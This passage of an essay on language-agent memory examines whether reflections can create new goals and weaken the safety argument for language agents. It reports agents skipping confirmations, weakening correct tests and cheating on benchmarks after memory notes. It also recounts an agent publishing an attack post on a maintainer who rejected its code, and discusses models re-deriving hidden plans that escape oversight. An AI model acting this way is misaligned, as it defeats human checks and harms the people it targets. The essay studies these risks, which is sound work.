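It also makes the account harder to apply. Smallville has a single memory stream, and the software can put the same reflection into an interview, a reaction and a day plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves describe reflection as a process in which the agent generalises about its values as well as its relationships. If the program kept facts and goals in separate files, we could see when a sentence moved from facts to goals. Without that separation, we would have to follow a sentence into every prompt to know what it does. Even then, its role depends partly on whether the model turns "dedicated" into a plan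 for twenty minutes or for the whole day.

One remedy is to store each sentence's role along with its words. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, 2026) studies agents that save a user's claims in lasting memory, and argues that safety rules must cover what an agent writes there as well as what it says. It recommends controls that keep the source, role and scope of stored content. A label might mark Klaus's reflection as a description, not an instruction, that the model inferred from two days of reading. This would help only if the planning model followed the label.

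Other designers worry about the effect of consolidation, which means condensing memories into more general knowledge. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, observe that designers conventionally treat it as an operation that changes the agent. As their title indicates, they want consolidation that preserves the agent's identity. Klaus, for example, would learn from his two days in the library and remain the same agent.

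### Goals in readable language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use their account to argue that language agents are safer than systems that learn goals through rewards. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. Such an agent could do great harm if people lost control of it.

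Specifying a goal is difficult. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over. If someone instead tells a language agent in English to put the red brick on the blue one, the model's common sense should rule out flipping it.

Their second argument is about means and ends. Researchers trained an agent to open chests in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to an environment with many keys and few chests, they found that it had also learned the goal of collecting keys, because the rewards had reinforced the means along with the end. A language agent that knows what keys are for should collect only as many as it needs.

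Reflection could bring this problem back. A language agent might spend an afternoon collecting keys because someone asked it to open chests. Suppose the software then uses a Smallville-style prompt to ask the model what it can infer from twenty records about keys. The model may conclude that the agent is a passionate key collector, particularly if retrieval has left out the request. Like the reward-based learner, the model would be inferring a goal from behavior that fits more than one. The language agent has an advantage because the original request still exists as readable text, so the software could include it in every reflection prompt.

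The third argument is that people can read an agent's stored beliefs, desires and plans. They can look for dangerous ones, or have another model do it, and stop the agent before it acts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest, for example, having GPT-4 grade each plan for how dangerous it is and how well it serves the goal.

To estimate how much all this helps, they start from figures by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Assuming that someone develops AGI, he multiplies the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, that some systems encounter inputs that make them seek power, that they succeed in permanently disempowering humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe:

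$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

In their more optimistic illustration, language agents reduce the first and third probabilities to a tenth and the second to half:

$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

The risk falls from about 10% to 0.05%. With smaller reductions it falls to 1.9%. These are illustrations and the authors find precise figures hard to justify, but the multiplication is useful for seeing what reflection could undo. If reflections kept changing an agent's goals, specifying them well at the start would be worth much less. Suppose it were worth nothing, so that the first two probabilities returned to Carlsmith's values, while people could still read the new goals and step in. The result would be

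$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.01$$

That is twenty times the optimistic figure but a tenth of Carlsmith's. So even if a reflection creates aims, part of the safety argument still holds, provided that the aims appear in text that somebody checks.

### Replies to the safety argument

When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their paper on an online forum, one reader questioned whether stored sentences mean what they appear to mean. The reader imagined a program that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it again on retrieval, so that "Do not write a poem" is an order to write one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that sentences need not have their ordinary meaning, as long as the program's design shows how to translate them. This answer works well for a list of tasks, where one rule covers every entry. Translating Klaus's memory stream would require a rule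 for when a description counts as a direction and how strongly, and the program has none.

Another exchange was about aims that never appear in memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, because the language model's weights don't change while the agent runs, a model with a secret long-term plan would have to store it in the agent's memory, where people could read it. A critic replied that the model could work out the same plan again whenever it received a similar prompt. Something like this could happen in Smallville without any deception. If the model tended to steer every student towards an academic career, it could do so each morning from the same summary. Klaus's schedule would show the hours of study, but nothing in his memory would say that he was aiming for an academic career.

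The authors also assume that the language model has no information that its answers are driving an agent. This is plausible for Smallville, where the prompts are third-person questions about Klaus or Eddy. The assumption doesn't hold for the many newer agents whose prompts explain how their memory works and invite them to edit it.

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues more broadly that when agents learn as they work, new beliefs can change what their existing values require. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian, and an AI system instructed to be helpful to people would apply that instruction very differently if it concluded that some animals or other AI systems count as people. Herd also expects that an agent reflecting on its values may make them more coherent and then hold on to the result, which could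 be good or bad.

A Humean can accept the vegetarian example, because the child already cared about animals and learned from the new belief what caring about them involved. On the scale used here, avoiding meat is a specified aim or a derived means. But Herd's argument holds even if the aim isn't new in a deeper sense, because an agent that reinterprets "people" could behave in ways its designers never wanted while keeping the same sentence as its goal.

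An agent might also arrive at such questions through ordinary task management. After finishing a subtask, it has to remember what the subtask and the larger task were for. Each answer leads to a more general goal, until the agent reaches one that nobody has defined precisely. An agent that is good at clarifying vague instructions could clarify that goal too.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument holds in full only if reflections preserve the original goal and the difference between means and ends. If reflections do add or reinterpret an aim, someone must be able to see the change in time to stop it. Comparing plans with the current goal isn't enough, because a plan can serve a goal that has been rewritten. Herd's argument requires only that reflections change how an agent applies its values, and even a faithful restatement could do that if it led the agent to apply an old value to a new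 case.

Goldstein has since given more weight to this kind of risk. In a reply to critics in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give AI systems forming goals that conflict with human ones as one reason to doubt that alignment will succeed. This is compatible with the earlier paper, which claimed only that language agents are safer than the alternatives.

### Evidence from agents in use

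Liang and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, give experimental evidence that ordinary notes can direct behaviour in situations very different from those in which they were written. In one experiment, users asked agents to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores. The agents then also skipped confirmation and checks on simulated high-stakes tasks. In another, agents wrote memory notes while legitimately repairing out-of-date software tests. With these notes in memory, they later weakened correct tests that were catching broken safeguards. The notes also led to more cheating on ImpossibleBench, which gives agents coding tasks they can't pass honestly. The increase was larger for stronger Claude models.

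Agents sometimes overgeneralised when they wrote a note and sometimes when they acted on one. The second error bears directly on the puzzle about Klaus, because it suggests that a model can turn a stored record into a policy that goes beyond it. But the experiments mostly show changes in how agents carried out tasks that someone else had set. An agent doesn't organise its plans around skipping a check, so these results are better evidence of lower standards than of new aims.

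Outside experiments, memory can change what an agent pursues when a person directs the change. In the AI Village, a public project, agents work on goals set by people. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), the organisers told the agents on 25 May 2026 that they could write in their memory that running a YouTube channel was done. The next goal was to improve that memory. The agents' aim did change, but they adopted the new one from the organisers rather than forming it through reflection.

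In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and a post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. The anonymous operator later said that the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and that nobody had told it to write the post.

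The operator also released the file that described the agent's character, and *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces it. The file mixes descriptions, such as that the agent is important and a "scientific programming God", with commands, such as not to stand down when it is right. It ends with an invitation to update the file "as you learn who you are". In a later post, the agent called the file "the best summary of what I try to be", treating a self-description as a standard to live up to.

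If the agent had written the combative lines itself and then acted on them, this would be close to a reflection changing a deployed agent's conduct. The operator doesn't know when two of those lines, one about not standing down and one about championing free speech, were added or changed. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The 75% covers both a file written by the operator and one gradually changed by the agent's own edits, and he thinks a mixture is most likely. The operator also switched between several models, which could have caused a change in behaviour.

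Even if the agent added the two lines itself, that would not amount to a new aim. Shambaugh thinks the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code, which would make the attack a means derived from an existing goal. The agent later published an apology and made no other attacks, so there is little sign that its plans were organised around fighting maintainers. A dated history of the file could show who added the two lines, but finding out whether they changed what the agent pursued would also require running the agent with and without them.
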